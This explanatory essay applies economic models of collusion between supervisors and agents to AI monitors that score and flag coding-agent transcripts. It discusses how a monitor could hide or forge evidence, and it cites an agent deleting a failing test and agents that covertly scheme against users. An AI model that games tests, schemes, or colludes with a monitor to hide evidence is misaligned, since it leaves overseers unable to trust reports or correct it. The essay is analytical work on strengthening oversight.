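# Hard and soft evidence in supervisors' reports and in the output of AI monitors

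## What makes a supervisor's report hard or soft evidence?

In the economics of organisations, hard evidence is evidence that its recipient can verify, and soft evidence is a claim that the recipient has to take on trust. The distinction matters when someone relies on a supervisor to watch work he cannot watch himself, as shareholders rely on an auditor or an employer on a foreman. The supervisor may have reasons to cover for the person he watches, and the harm he can do then depends a good deal on whether he has to produce evidence that can be checked. Economists have studied the problem since the mid-1980s, when Jean Tirole built a model of collusion in which the supervisor can hide what he found but cannot fabricate it. Companies that develop AI now face a version of this problem, because they use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and must decide how far to trust the monitors' reports.

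The economists' names for the three parties apply in both settings. The principal wants a task done well and relies on someone else to oversee it. The agent does the task. The supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal.

### A production engineer and an AI monitor

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, illustrates the arrangement with a factory. A worker (the agent) makes pieces, some of them faulty. The management (the principal) sees only that he has delivered them. It cannot tie his pay to their true quality, partly because faults may be discovered too late, and partly because the management could cheat, for instance by delaying payment on the excuse that it does not know the quality yet. So it employs a production engineer (the supervisor), who counts the faulty pieces in a sample of fixed size and reports to the management.

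Tirole calls what the engineer sees in the sample "primitive information" and what he passes on "communicative information". The two differ only if the engineer can misrepresent what he saw, and here he can forge evidence to understate the number of faults. On a fixed salary he gains nothing by doing so unless the worker rewards him with a favour, usually not cash, that the management cannot see. Economists use "collusion" to mean a hidden agreement like this one, in which supervisor and agent coordinate their reports or conduct against the principal's interest.

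In the AI case, the agent is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the results, and that works through a programming job largely by itself. The software around it stores a transcript of its messages, its tool calls (the commands it issued), their results and, where available, its written reasoning. A company that runs many such agents soon has more transcripts than its staff can read, so it gives them to a second AI system, the monitor, which takes the engineer's place. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor in daily use, which OpenAI built with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It reviews the company's internal coding-agent sessions after they end, examining both tool use and reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

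*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how to detect agents that covertly work against their users, defines a monitor as a language model paired with a prompt. The study's monitor receives the user's queries, the tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's reasoning. It writes out its own reasoning, then rates how suspicious the agent's behaviour looks with a whole number from 1 to 10. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can spot trouble in planned actions, uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that the agent has done nothing suspicious, 50 means complete uncertainty, and 100 means certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable.

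Such a number is a suspicion score. A flag is a monitor's more definite report that a particular transcript contains misbehaviour. A company can turn scores into flags by choosing a cut-off and passing everything above it to a person. It cannot set the cut-off very low because, as *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* points out, false alarms would overwhelm the more expensive oversight that follows.

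### What the principal can check

Suppose the engineer reports four faulty pieces in a sample of fifty. If he puts four cracked pieces on the manager's desk, and the manager can see or measure the cracks, the report is hard evidence. If he only gives the number, the report is soft, since he could have said "four" whatever the sample contained. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, defines hard information as "verifiable but hideable" and soft information as "unverifiable".

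Evidence is hard to the extent that what a supervisor can report depends on what he saw. In the version of Tirole's model that Baliga uses, the supervisor either learns that the agent's costs are low or learns nothing. If the evidence is hard, a supervisor who learns that costs are low can either show it or report that he learned nothing, while a supervisor who learned nothing can only say so. If the evidence is soft, the supervisor can make either report, whatever he learned.

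"I found nothing" is therefore a soft report even where findings are hard, because a supervisor can say it whether or not he found anything. Four cracked pieces on the desk prove that there were at least four, but a tray of sound pieces doesn't rule out that the engineer threw a cracked one away on his way upstairs.

Whether a fact counts as hard evidence also depends on who receives it. The cracked pieces are hard evidence for a manager with a gauge, but soft for a shareholder in another city who reads "four in fifty" in a quarterly report. The same applies when a monitor flags a transcript and quotes the command with which a coding agent deleted a failing test instead of repairing the program. The flag is hard evidence for the company's security staff, who have the transcript and can look the command up, provided the quotation is accurate, which software can check. It is soft for a customer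 who hears only that "our monitor found one incident" and has nothing to look up. For a manager who has the transcript but cannot read code, the evidence is partly hard, because he can confirm that the line is there but not that it did any damage. A principal can therefore harden the evidence he receives without changing the supervisor, by getting access to the record or hiring someone who understands it.

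One report can contain both hard and soft evidence. If a supervisor reports that the agent deleted the test to deceive the user, the deletion is checkable, but the motive is an interpretation and probably soft evidence for everybody, even if the agent's written reasoning lends it some support. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* makes a similar distinction, giving experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment or belief as an example of soft. But an experimental result is hard only to the extent that the reader can check it. If nobody outside the laboratory can see the data or repeat the procedure, outsiders have to take the experimenter's word for it.

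Soft evidence can be true, and even reliable. The engineer's bare "four" may be accurate, and an honest engineer with a good eye is well worth employing. The only problem is that the manager cannot tell his "four" from the "four" of an engineer who never opened the crate.

### Conceal, distort, or never find out

A supervisor can manipulate information by concealing it, distorting it, or preventing it from being created. Tirole and the economists who followed him took much of their evidence from two sociologists who had studied workplaces, Michel Crozier in France and Melville Dalton in the United States. Together, their studies include an example of each kind of manipulation.

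Crozier studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. In Tirole's summary, he found that it was very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because they sided with their employees most of the time. The technical engineer similarly protected the privileges of his maintenance workers. This is mostly concealment, because the foreman knows what goes on in the shop and does not pass it on. But Crozier also describes controllers who falsified their information so that the group they controlled could reach satisfactory results. Crozier thought that common sense and even the general interest often pushed them to do it.

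Dalton describes blunter distortion at a plant he called Milo Fractionating. Managers there had learned that their careers depended on an excellent cost record, and they responded with what Dalton, in a passage Baliga quotes, calls "ingenious distortions of records". Some understated costs, and others overstated them by inventing personnel or inflating the price of equipment. Chemists at the plant also falsified laboratory measurements. A series of vats was supposed to hold a solution at a set strength, temperature and rate of flow, but the solution was about three times too strong and some ten degrees too warm, and it flowed at double the expected rate. The chemists sampled it every day and reported that every point met the laboratory's ideal, using "graphite analysis", which presumably meant writing in the desired figures with a pencil. Baliga brings up the plant because Tirole assumes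 that evidence is hard, meaning that a supervisor can hide findings but not invent them. Under that assumption, the chemists could have left the log blank but could not have filled it with false readings.

Dalton also supplies the example of information that was never created. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* cites Dalton's observation that safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before a visit so that they would not see unsafe practices they would feel obliged to report. The inspectors seem to have been unwilling to suppress a violation once they had seen it, and the call spared them that choice. It also left the principal worse off than ordinary concealment would have, because there was no suppressed note for a later investigator to find.

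### Three grades of evidence

The later literature classifies evidence by whether a supervisor can conceal or fabricate it, and whether he needs help to do so. Cont distinguishes three grades. The first is hard, non-forgeable evidence, which is verifiable and which the supervisor can only hide. The second is hard but forgeable evidence, where the supervisor can fabricate a verifiable report if the agent helps him. Cont credits this case to Kofman and Lawarree's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), which models auditors who report to shareholders on a manager and may collude with him. The third is soft information, where the supervisor has no proof to offer and can therefore report anything.

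The differences are easiest to see in Cont's set-up, where a supervisor investigates whether an agent's productivity is high or low and sometimes learns nothing.

| Grade | Reports open to a supervisor who saw "high" | Reports open to a supervisor who saw nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hideable only | "High" or "nothing" | "Nothing" |
| Forgeable with the agent's help | "High" or "nothing"; also "low" if the agent helps | "Nothing"; also "high" or "low" if the agent helps |
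| Soft | Any of the three, unaided | Any of the three, unaided |

Cont ranks the grades in this order, from the least to the most serious problem for the principal, because he argues that under collusion a truthful report costs more to obtain as the information becomes less reliable. In his own model, however, the lower two grades turn out to be equivalent. In his examples, a supervisor who leaves a manager's perquisites out of his report is hiding hard information. An auditor who reviews a credit department using files selected by its manager is working with forgeable information, because the manager controls the impression the files give even if every document is authentic. His examples of soft information are altered payrolls, fictitious staff and manipulated quality tests.

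That last group shows again how much the hardness of evidence depends on the principal. A payroll with invented names is soft evidence for an owner who never visits the plant, but an owner who can visit and count the workers would quickly catch the fraud.

In the middle grade, the supervisor can manufacture evidence only with the agent's help. An agent will gladly help to manufacture evidence in his own favour but has no obvious reason to do so against himself. At this grade, a damaging report is therefore still quite useful to the principal and a flattering one is of little use, whereas a soft report is equally easy to invent in either direction.

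The same grades apply fairly directly to an AI monitor's output. If neither the coding agent nor the monitor can alter the stored transcript, the monitor can hide an exact line from it but can't forge one. A progress log written by the coding agent is forgeable with the agent's help, since the agent can write whatever the monitor would need to cite. A suspicion score with no evidence attached is soft.

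### The other meaning of "hard"

In finance, "hard" and "soft" have another sense. Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative information that is easy to store, can be transmitted impersonally, and has content that does not depend on how it was collected. A borrower's credit score is hard, and a loan officer's impression of the borrower's character is soft. This definition concerns the form of the information and how easily it can be passed on, not whether the recipient could catch the sender in a lie.

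A suspicion score of 87 is hard evidence in the sense used in finance, because it is a number that takes up almost no space and that a monitor can send to anyone. But it is soft in the sense that matters for collusion, because a monitor can attach an 87 to any transcript, and the principal cannot tell from the number whether the monitor had any basis for it.

A score's exactness doesn't make it harder evidence. *PreAct-Bench* prompts the monitor to give precise scores, not only multiples of 5 or 10, so a score of 87 rather than 85 may reflect only that instruction. The prompt also suggests reading the score as the probability that the transcript contains something unethical. A principal could test that reading on many transcripts he already knew to be ethical or unethical, by counting how many of those scored 87 did contain something unethical. This would show him how far to trust the monitor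 in general, but he still couldn't check its score for a particular transcript, which even a monitor with an excellent record could misreport.

Even by the financial definition, the score is not an ideal example of hard evidence, because its meaning depends on how someone collected it. A 5 means almost complete innocence on the scale of *PreAct-Bench* but is near the middle of the scale from 1 to 10. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, a 5 may not express a judgment at all, because the researchers record it by default when the monitor refuses to answer or gives no usable number.

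A quotation from the transcript has roughly the opposite properties. It is text, it may need a page of context and a programmer to explain it, and nobody can average it with quotations from other sessions. Finance researchers would call most of these properties soft. But a principal who holds the record can look up the line, which makes it hard evidence in the sense needed for Tirole's model.

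## What can collusion still achieve when evidence can be hidden but not forged?

If a supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it, the only lie open to him is to report that he found nothing. How much the principal loses from that lie depends on how much the supervisor's silence is worth to the agent and how easily the agent can pay for it. Tirole worked this out in the 1986 journal version of *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for his Nobel prize in economics, calls the model "the workhorse for modeling hierarchies in organizations".

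### Profit, effort and four states of nature

The agent's work brings the principal a profit x, where

x = θ + e.

Here e is the agent's effort and θ (theta) is his productivity, meaning everything else that makes the job easy or hard, such as the condition of the machines. Productivity is either low or high, and Δθ is the difference between the two values. The principal sees the profit but not the effort and productivity that make it up, so he cannot tell an agent who worked hard on bad machines from one who worked little on good ones. Effort costs the agent g(e), measured in money, and each further unit costs him more than the last.

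The agent always knows θ before he decides how hard to work. The supervisor only sometimes does, which gives four "states of nature":

- State 1: productivity is low, and the supervisor observes it.
- State 2: productivity is low, and the supervisor observes nothing.
- State 3: productivity is high, and the supervisor observes nothing.
- State 4: productivity is high, and the supervisor observes it.

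Because the evidence is hard, the supervisor can pass state 4 off as state 3, or state 1 as state 2, but not the reverse.

The agent likes proof that productivity is low, because it excuses a poor profit, and dislikes proof that productivity is high, because it removes that excuse. If an AI monitor quoted the command a coding agent used to delete a test, that would be evidence the coding agent dislikes, although it is less clear what would correspond to wages and bribes in that setting.

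The principal first offers a contract to the agent and the supervisor, who accept it before either knows the state θ. The agent then learns θ. The supervisor learns either θ or nothing, and the agent knows which. The agent works, the profit comes in, the supervisor reports, and the principal pays a wage S to the supervisor and W to the agent. Both wages can depend only on the profit and the report, since the principal sees nothing else. The principal cares only about his average profit after wages, whereas the agent and supervisor are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a steady wage to a gamble with the same average.

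### The best contract with an honest supervisor

Tirole's Proposition 1 describes the contract the principal would choose if he had no collusion to fear. It is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are only an illustration, but they satisfy the model's conditions. Let productivity be 20 or 24, let the four states be equally likely, and let effort cost the agent e²/20. One more unit of effort always adds one unit of profit, so it is worth having until it costs the agent one unit too, which happens at an effort of 10. If the agent is risk-averse to a suitable degree, the best contract looks like this:

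| State | Productivity | Supervisor reports | Effort | Profit | Agent's wage | Wage minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | nothing | 8 | 28 | 12 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 24 | nothing | 10 | 34 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 10 | 34 | 15 | 10 |

The supervisor gets the same wage in every state. He has no reason to lie, so there is no point in making him bear any risk.

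The agent's wage is highest in state 3, where he has good machines and nobody can prove it. He could then loaf, putting in an effort of 4 instead of 10. The profit would be 28, just as in state 2, and the principal would take him for an honest worker with bad machines. He would collect 12, bear an effort cost of only 0.8, and keep 11.2. To make him work properly, the contract has to leave him at least as much for a profit of 34. In symbols,

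W₃ − g(e₃) ≥ W₂ − g(e₂ − Δθ).

The amount the agent earns this way, purely because he knows something the principal doesn't, is called an information rent. The principal keeps it down by asking for less effort in state 2. If he asked for an effort of 10 there, the agent could save 3.2 in effort costs by loafing in state 3, but at 8 the agent saves only 2.4. The lower effort makes state 2 slightly inefficient, because the principal loses 2 units of profit while the agent's effort cost falls by only 1.8. Cutting effort further would lose the principal more than he gained.

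This inequality ensures that the agent has no reason to deliver a profit of 28 when he could deliver 34. The principal can pay W₂ and W₃ without knowing the state, because the wage depends on the profit as well as on the report. When the supervisor reports nothing, W₂ is the wage for a profit of 28 and W₃ is the wage for a profit of 34. Wu (2010) overlooks this in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, which claims that the inequality is a bug that undermines Tirole's whole paper. Wu argues that W₂ and W₃ are meaningless because the principal cannot tell state 2 from state 3.

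### What the supervisor's silence is worth

The contract fails in state 4. The supervisor has proof that productivity is high, and if he shows it, the agent earns 15. If he says nothing, the principal sees a profit of 34 with no evidence, concludes that the state is 3, and pays the agent 16.2. The agent does the same work either way, so he gains 1.2 from the supervisor's silence. The supervisor earns a flat wage, so any favour from the agent is enough to persuade him to hide the proof. If they split the gain equally, each is 0.6 better off, and the principal pays the state 3 wage whenever productivity is high.

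In state 1, by contrast, the supervisor's proof raises what the agent keeps from 8.8 to 10, so the agent wants the principal to see it, and nobody needs to reward the supervisor for showing it.

Tirole adds coalition constraints to the principal's problem to rule out such deals. In the 1986 model, whoever receives a bribe gets the full amount paid. The supervisor and agent will therefore misreport whenever doing so raises their joint income, however that income is initially divided, so the contract must ensure that misreporting never raises it.

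| State | What the two could agree to do | Condition that leaves them no joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hide the proof of high productivity | S₄ + W₄ − g(e₄) ≥ S₃ + W₃ − g(e₃) |
| 3 | Deliver the low profit of state 2 | S₃ + W₃ − g(e₃) ≥ S₂ + W₂ − g(e₂ − Δθ) |
| 1 | Hide the proof of low productivity | S₁ + W₁ − g(e₁) ≥ S₂ + W₂ − g(e₂) |

The principal loses nothing by insisting on a contract that leaves no room for collusion, even though tolerating a little might seem to save him money. Suppose he let the two collude in state 4, and each ended up with 0.6 extra. He could instead write those amounts into the contract as payment for an honest report. The two would get what the hidden deal would have given them, at the same cost to him, and he would have the evidence. He might then find a better way to divide the money than the one they would have chosen.

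The constraints for states 3 and 4 bind, meaning the best contract only just satisfies them and the principal could do better if either were lifted. The constraint for state 1 doesn't bind, because hiding favourable evidence would leave the pair worse off.

The state 4 constraint obviously matters, but it is less obvious why the state 3 constraint binds. To discourage hiding, the principal would like to pay the supervisor very little for reporting nothing when the profit is 34, because a supervisor and agent who were hiding evidence would produce that combination. The principal has less reason to cut this pay when the profit is 28. But if the supervisor earned more at 28 than at 34, the supervisor would prefer a profit of 28. In state 3 the agent is equally well off with either profit, so a small favour from the supervisor would persuade him to loaf and produce 28. The principal therefore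 has to pay the supervisor the same for reporting nothing at either profit, which gives S₂ = S₃.

### Paying for unwelcome evidence

Tirole's Lemma 1 and Propositions 2 to 4 concern the best contract under these constraints. The principal now pays the supervisor a reward for evidence that hurts the agent. With a risk-averse supervisor, the wages come out in the order

S₄ > S₁ > S₂ = S₃.

The supervisor earns most when he proves that productivity is high, least when he reports nothing, and something in between when he proves that productivity is low. He needs no incentive to show that productivity is low, but the principal has no reason to lower his pay for it either, since only reporting nothing has to be made unattractive.

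How much this costs depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. Suppose he would take the job for a steady wage of 5 and the agent's wages stay as in the table above. The reward for proof of high productivity has to be at least 1.2, the amount the agent gains if the supervisor hides the proof.

A risk-neutral supervisor cares only about his average wage. The principal can offer him 4.7 in the first three states and 5.9 in state 4. Each state has a one-in-four chance, so the average is still 5 and the supervisor accepts. He now loses 1.2 by hiding the proof, which is the most the agent could offer him to hide it. The threat of collusion therefore costs the principal nothing, because he gets the same evidence and pays no more on average than he would pay an honest supervisor.

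The same offer isn't enough for a risk-averse supervisor, because his wage would depend on what he happens to find and he wants a higher average wage to make up for that risk. For small rewards, this premium grows roughly with the square of the reward, so doubling the agent's stake about quadruples the premium.

The extreme case is an infinitely risk-averse supervisor, who judges a contract by the worst wage it could pay him. The principal can't pay him less than 5 when he reports nothing, and so can't recover any of the reward. If someone must receive an extra 1.2 in state 4, the principal would rather give it to the agent, who values it when he signs and will accept somewhat lower pay elsewhere in return. But the agent then earns the same in state 4 as in state 3, so he has no reason to fear the supervisor's proof, and the principal has no use for any of the unfavourable evidence.

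Even a supervisor who is entirely on the agent's side is useful, because he can't forge evidence of low productivity. His evidence therefore distinguishes an agent with bad machines from one who only claims to have them.

### The supervisor as the agent's advocate

A supervisor on a flat wage, with an agent who can do him favours, will present evidence that helps the agent and withhold the rest, much as a defence lawyer does for a client. Crozier found foremen siding with their employees in this way. In Tirole's model, a supervisor will do this even without loyalty or friendship if the agent stands to lose more from the evidence than the principal pays for it.

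An advocate's silence carries some information. In the numerical example, an honest supervisor reports nothing in states 2 and 3, so his silence leaves the chance of high productivity at one half. An advocate also reports nothing in state 4, so his silence raises that chance to two thirds. But if the principal treated every silence as proof of high productivity, he would punish the agent in state 2, who has bad machines but can't prove it.

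Between the two extremes of risk aversion, the principal buys some of the unfavourable evidence and also tries to lower its price by reducing what the agent gains from hiding it. He can raise the agent's wage in state 4, and he can reduce the agent's rent in state 3 by asking for still less effort in state 2. In the example, if he asks for 6 units of effort in state 2 instead of 8, loafing in state 3 saves the agent only 1.6 in effort costs instead of 2.4. The principal gives up more profit in state 2, but the agent can no longer offer the supervisor as much.

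An agent has low-powered incentives when his pay depends only weakly on his results. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the general lesson of the work that followed Tirole's article is that low-powered incentives can be a sensible response to the threat of collusion. Incentives are weakened most for an agent who says his job is difficult but cannot prove it.

Laffont and Tirole applied the same reasoning to regulated industries in 1991. Their principal is a higher authority, such as a legislature, and the supervisor is a regulatory agency that sometimes obtains verifiable evidence of a firm's costs. The firm is happy for the agency to publish evidence that its costs are high, but it will pay to suppress evidence that they are low, up to the rent it would earn by passing for a high-cost firm. The payment need not be cash, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the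 example of a lucrative job for the regulator.

The authority can outbid the firm by paying the agency for every report of low costs, but it has to raise that money through taxes, which impose costs of their own. Or it can shrink the firm's rent by moving closer to a cost-plus contract, which reimburses whatever the firm spends. Such a contract gives the firm little reason to economise, but it also leaves a low-cost firm little to gain from posing as a high-cost one, and so little to offer as a bribe. A contract that looks wasteful may therefore be the best available where the regulator is easy to capture, though an outsider would need to know the industry well to tell it from one that really is wasteful.

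### The 1992 version, with costly bribes

Tirole later set out a simpler model in a survey chapter, *Collusion and the theory of organizations* (usually cited as Tirole 1992). The supervisor and agent are risk-neutral, so the cost of risk plays no part. Instead, the principal cannot pay either of them a negative wage, and a bribe can lose some of its value when it changes hands. Baliga restates the model in a form that is easy to work through with numbers.

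The principal wants one unit of a good that is worth 20 to him. The agent can supply it at a cost of either 10 or 2, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. This version of the model leaves out effort. If the cost is low, the supervisor finds proof of it with probability 0.6. If the cost is high, he finds nothing. The only evidence he can find is therefore proof of low cost, which the agent would like to hide.

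Without a supervisor, the principal has to choose a price to offer the agent. If he offers 2, only a low-cost agent accepts, and the principal's average gain is half of 18, or 9. If he offers 10, both types accept and he gains 10 for certain, so he offers 10. A low-cost agent then receives 8 more than the 2 he would have accepted.

With an honest supervisor, the principal can pay 2 whenever there is proof of low cost, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Otherwise he still pays 10. Gambling on a lower price when the supervisor finds nothing is even less attractive than it was without a supervisor, because the chance of a high cost is now about 71% instead of 50%. His expected cost is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6.

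If the supervisor can take bribes, an agent whose low cost the supervisor can prove will pay up to 8 to keep the proof hidden, since he would lose 8, the difference between 10 and 2, if it were shown. If half of any bribe is lost in transfer, the share that reaches the supervisor, k, is 0.5. The supervisor can then receive at most 4 from the agent, so the principal has to pay him 4 to show the proof. A reward of 3 would not be enough, because the agent could pay a bribe of 7, of which the supervisor would receive 3.5, and still come out 1 ahead. When the reward is 4, the agent would have to give up his whole gain to match it, so he no longer benefits from colluding.

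| What happens | Chance | Cost without a supervisor | Cost with an honest supervisor | Cost with a bribable supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's cost is high | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost is low, supervisor finds nothing | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost is low, supervisor finds proof | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Expected cost | | 10 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

Collusion changes only the row of the table in which the supervisor has something to hide. The possibility of a bribe costs the principal half of the 2.4 that an honest supervisor would have saved him, even though the reward prevents any bribe from being paid.

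Baliga gives the general formula for the expected cost with a bribable supervisor. If βH and βL are the high and low costs, Δβ is the difference between them, μ is the chance of a high cost and α the chance that the supervisor detects a low one, the cost is

μβH + (1 − μ)[α(βL + kΔβ) + (1 − α)βH].

Subtracting this from βH, the cost without a supervisor, leaves a saving of (1 − μ)α(1 − k)Δβ. With the numbers above, that is 2.4 × (1 − k). The saving falls steadily as bribes become easier to pay, from 2.4 when they are impossible (k = 0) to 1.2 when half of a bribe is lost. At k = 1 nothing is lost, and the saving is zero. The principal then has to pay the supervisor the full 8 for his proof and the agent 2, a total of 10, which is what he would pay without a supervisor.

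A more alert supervisor doesn't solve this. The size of the reward depends only on what the agent stands to lose and how much of a bribe reaches the supervisor, not on the chance of detection, α. At k = 0.5, raising α from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the saving from 1.2 to 1.6. At k = 1 it adds nothing, because the principal has to give away the whole value of every extra discovery. The formula also treats α as fixed, whether or not the supervisor makes an effort to monitor. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend the 1986 model to an agent who pays the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring.

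The result at k = 1 differs from that of the 1986 model, in which bribes also pass without loss but a risk-neutral supervisor costs the principal nothing extra. The results differ because only the 1986 model lets the principal penalize the supervisor for reporting nothing. In that model, the supervisor signs before he knows what he will find, and his wage can be as low as the principal likes. The principal in the example could therefore charge him 2.4 whenever he reports nothing and pay him 5.6 whenever he produces proof. The difference of 8 would be enough to outbid the agent, the supervisor would break even on average, and the expected cost would return to 7.6. In the 1992 model, the supervisor already knows what he has found when the principal makes the offer, and nobody can make him pay for having found nothing, so the principal cannot use penalties to recover the rewards.

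Real supervisors seem closer to the 1992 case. Few auditors would take a job in which they paid the client for every clean report, and a supervisor who did would have strong reasons to hope for problems. The weak point of the 1992 model is k, because the whole benefit of having a supervisor depends on bribes losing value, and the model includes no reason why they do. A cash payment that nobody can trace may lose very little, while a favour such as a future job may be worth much less to the supervisor than it costs the agent. If the principal can make favours harder to pass on, for instance by barring inspectors from later working for the firms they inspected, he can offer a smaller reward and keep more of the value of the evidence.

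All of these rewards are safe to offer only because a supervisor who found nothing cannot claim them. In the example, he finds nothing 70% of the time. If he could forge the proof, he would have a reason to claim the reward of 4 then too, so this simple reward would no longer work.

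## Is an uncheckable report worthless once supervisor and agent collude?

In his 1986 article, Tirole wrote that if the supervisor and the agent collude, "soft information becomes useless" (quoted in Cont). Later economists found several ways for a principal to benefit from reports he cannot check. All of them rely on some obstacle to collusion, such as a bribe that loses value when it is transferred or a secret that the agent keeps from the supervisor. Without such an obstacle, Tirole's claim has held up fairly well.

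### An inspector who can always report fewer faults

In the 1985 working paper that preceded the article, Tirole returns to the factory where an engineer samples a worker's pieces. He assumes that the engineer can always report fewer faults than he found, but not more, because the worker could successfully challenge the extra ones. The management sees only that the pieces arrived, so its payments can depend only on the engineer's report. The engineer and the worker can make any private deal they like.

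If the management pays less when the engineer reports many faults, he reports none, whatever was in the sample, and shares the money with the worker.

Suppose instead that it pays more for reports of many faults, much as the principal with hard evidence pays for unwelcome findings. An engineer who found five faults can report any number from zero to five and choose the one that pays best, while an engineer who found one fault can report only zero or one. More faults can therefore never reduce what the engineer and the worker earn together, so the worker has no reason to take care.

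Since neither scheme makes the worker try harder, the management might as well pay a flat amount. It then does better to dismiss the engineer, who draws a salary and tells it nothing. No payment can get a corrupt engineer to reveal any of his information, though an honest one would have revealed all of it for his salary.

Tirole calls the example extreme and says that the engineer is not useless in general. The result depends on the management seeing nothing but delivery. If it could also observe something related to quality, such as how many customers return the product, it could tie the engineer's pay to that and give him a reason to "put the screws" on the worker. A risk-neutral engineer could even pay a fixed sum to keep the whole profit, so any fault he covered up would cost him money. In both cases, however, the management relies on results it can see and doesn't need to believe the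 engineer's count.

### Why a reward for findings pays for invented ones

The reward of 4 that worked in the numerical example with hard evidence also fails when evidence can be forged. In that example, the good was worth 20 to the principal, and the agent's cost was equally likely to be 2 or 10. When the cost was low, the supervisor found proof of it with probability 0.6. The principal's average profit was 11.2, compared with 10 without a supervisor.

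Suppose now that the supervisor can forge the proof, that the contract is unchanged and, for simplicity, that no bribes are paid. When he claims that the cost is low, the principal offers the agent a price of 2, and the supervisor gets 4 if the agent supplies the good. A supervisor who found nothing knows that the chance of a low cost is 0.2 in 0.7, or two in seven. He earns nothing if he admits this, but claiming a low cost earns him 4 whenever the cost is in fact low, or about 1.14 on average, so he claims a low cost every time.

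The principal now always offers 2, which low-cost agents accept and high-cost agents refuse. He earns 20 − 2 − 4 = 14 half of the time, so his average profit is 7, which is 3 less than he would make without a supervisor. Each low-cost agent costs him 6 in total instead of 10, which saves him 2 on average. But he loses a profit of 10 on every high-cost agent who refuses, which costs him 5 on average.

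Paying the supervisor only when the agent supplies partly protects the principal, because the supervisor earns nothing from a false claim about a high-cost agent. But the principal still pays for lucky guesses. In the 20% of cases where the cost is low and the supervisor has found nothing, he collects the full reward by claiming a finding.

A smaller reward would not help. As long as the reward is positive, the supervisor claims a low cost every time, so the principal learns nothing from the claim. The principal is in effect offering 2 to everyone, which would earn the principal 9 even if the supervisor worked for free. Without a reward, the supervisor has no reason to invent findings, but the smallest bribe will persuade him to hide a real one.

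Any reward that outbids the agent is thus also a reward for invention. With soft evidence and this kind of contract, the best the principal can do is to ignore the supervisor and earn 10. (If bribes can pass, an agent might also pay the supervisor to drop a false claim, which is extortion.)

### Two reports that must match

Baliga found a contract that does better. In this model the agent knows what the supervisor found, so the principal can ask both of them. They announce "low cost" or "nothing" at the same time, and the agent then decides whether to supply the good. Neither of them gets anything unless he supplies it, in which case the payments in the example are as follows.

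| Announcements | Agent receives | Supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "low cost" | 2 | 4 |
| Both say "nothing" | 10 | 0 |
| They differ | 0 | 0 |

If both tell the truth, the principal pays exactly what he would pay with hard evidence, and his average profit is again 11.2.

The supervisor can no longer gain by inventing a finding on his own. If he found nothing and claims a low cost, an honest agent contradicts him and he gets nothing. He also cannot gain by hiding proof on his own, because he would lose the 4.

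That leaves lies that the two tell together, and there are three situations in which they might try one.

| Situation | Joint lie | Agent's gain or loss | Supervisor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is low, supervisor has proof | "Nothing" | +8 | −4 |
| Cost is low, supervisor found nothing | "Low cost" | −8 | +4 |
| Cost is high, supervisor found nothing | "Low cost" | −8 if he supplies | +4 if the agent supplies |

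When there is proof, the agent cannot outbid the reward of 4, just as with hard evidence, because half of any bribe is lost. When there is no proof, the supervisor is the one who wants to lie, but giving the agent his entire reward would cover only half of the agent's loss.

Under the contract, the supervisor profits when both say "low cost" and the agent profits when both say "nothing", so whatever the truth is, at least one of them loses by misreporting it. Baliga also considers a principal who bribes one of them to contradict the other. The remedy is to fine the principal heavily whenever the announcements differ.

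### Silence without a bribe

Baliga shows that soft evidence can be as good as hard evidence in this model, so it is also worthless wherever hard evidence is, such as when a bribe loses none of its value in the transfer. He suggests, more speculatively, that collusion becomes more expensive as more people share the information, so the principal may gain by asking several of them.

The agent must also know what the supervisor found. Suppose the agent knows only that his own cost is low. If the supervisor says "low cost", the agent makes no profit whether he agrees or not. If the supervisor says "nothing", the agent makes 8 by agreeing. The agent's safest choice is therefore always to say "nothing", so he would contradict the supervisor whenever the supervisor had proof.

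The same reasoning causes trouble even when the agent does know. Baliga proves that honest announcements are an equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by changing his announcement if the other doesn't change his. But the payments also allow an equilibrium in which both always say "nothing". A supervisor who has proof but expects the agent to say "nothing" gets no payment if he says "low cost", because the announcements differ, and no payment if he says "nothing". He therefore has no reason to speak up, and the agent is better off by 8.

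This equilibrium involves no bribe and requires no agreement between the supervisor and the agent. Baliga's test for collusion, which checks for a side deal that would make both of them better off, doesn't exclude it, because the supervisor would have to persuade the agent to give up 8 for the sake of a reward of 4.

The principal then pays 10 every time and earns 10, as if he had no supervisor. This is still more than the 7 he would earn if he rewarded unsupported claims. But Baliga's contract then makes honest reporting possible, not certain, and the agent, who earns nothing from honesty when there is proof, would prefer the silent equilibrium. The principal can't fix this by paying the supervisor for contradicting a silent agent, because a supervisor who had found nothing would then contradict the agent too.

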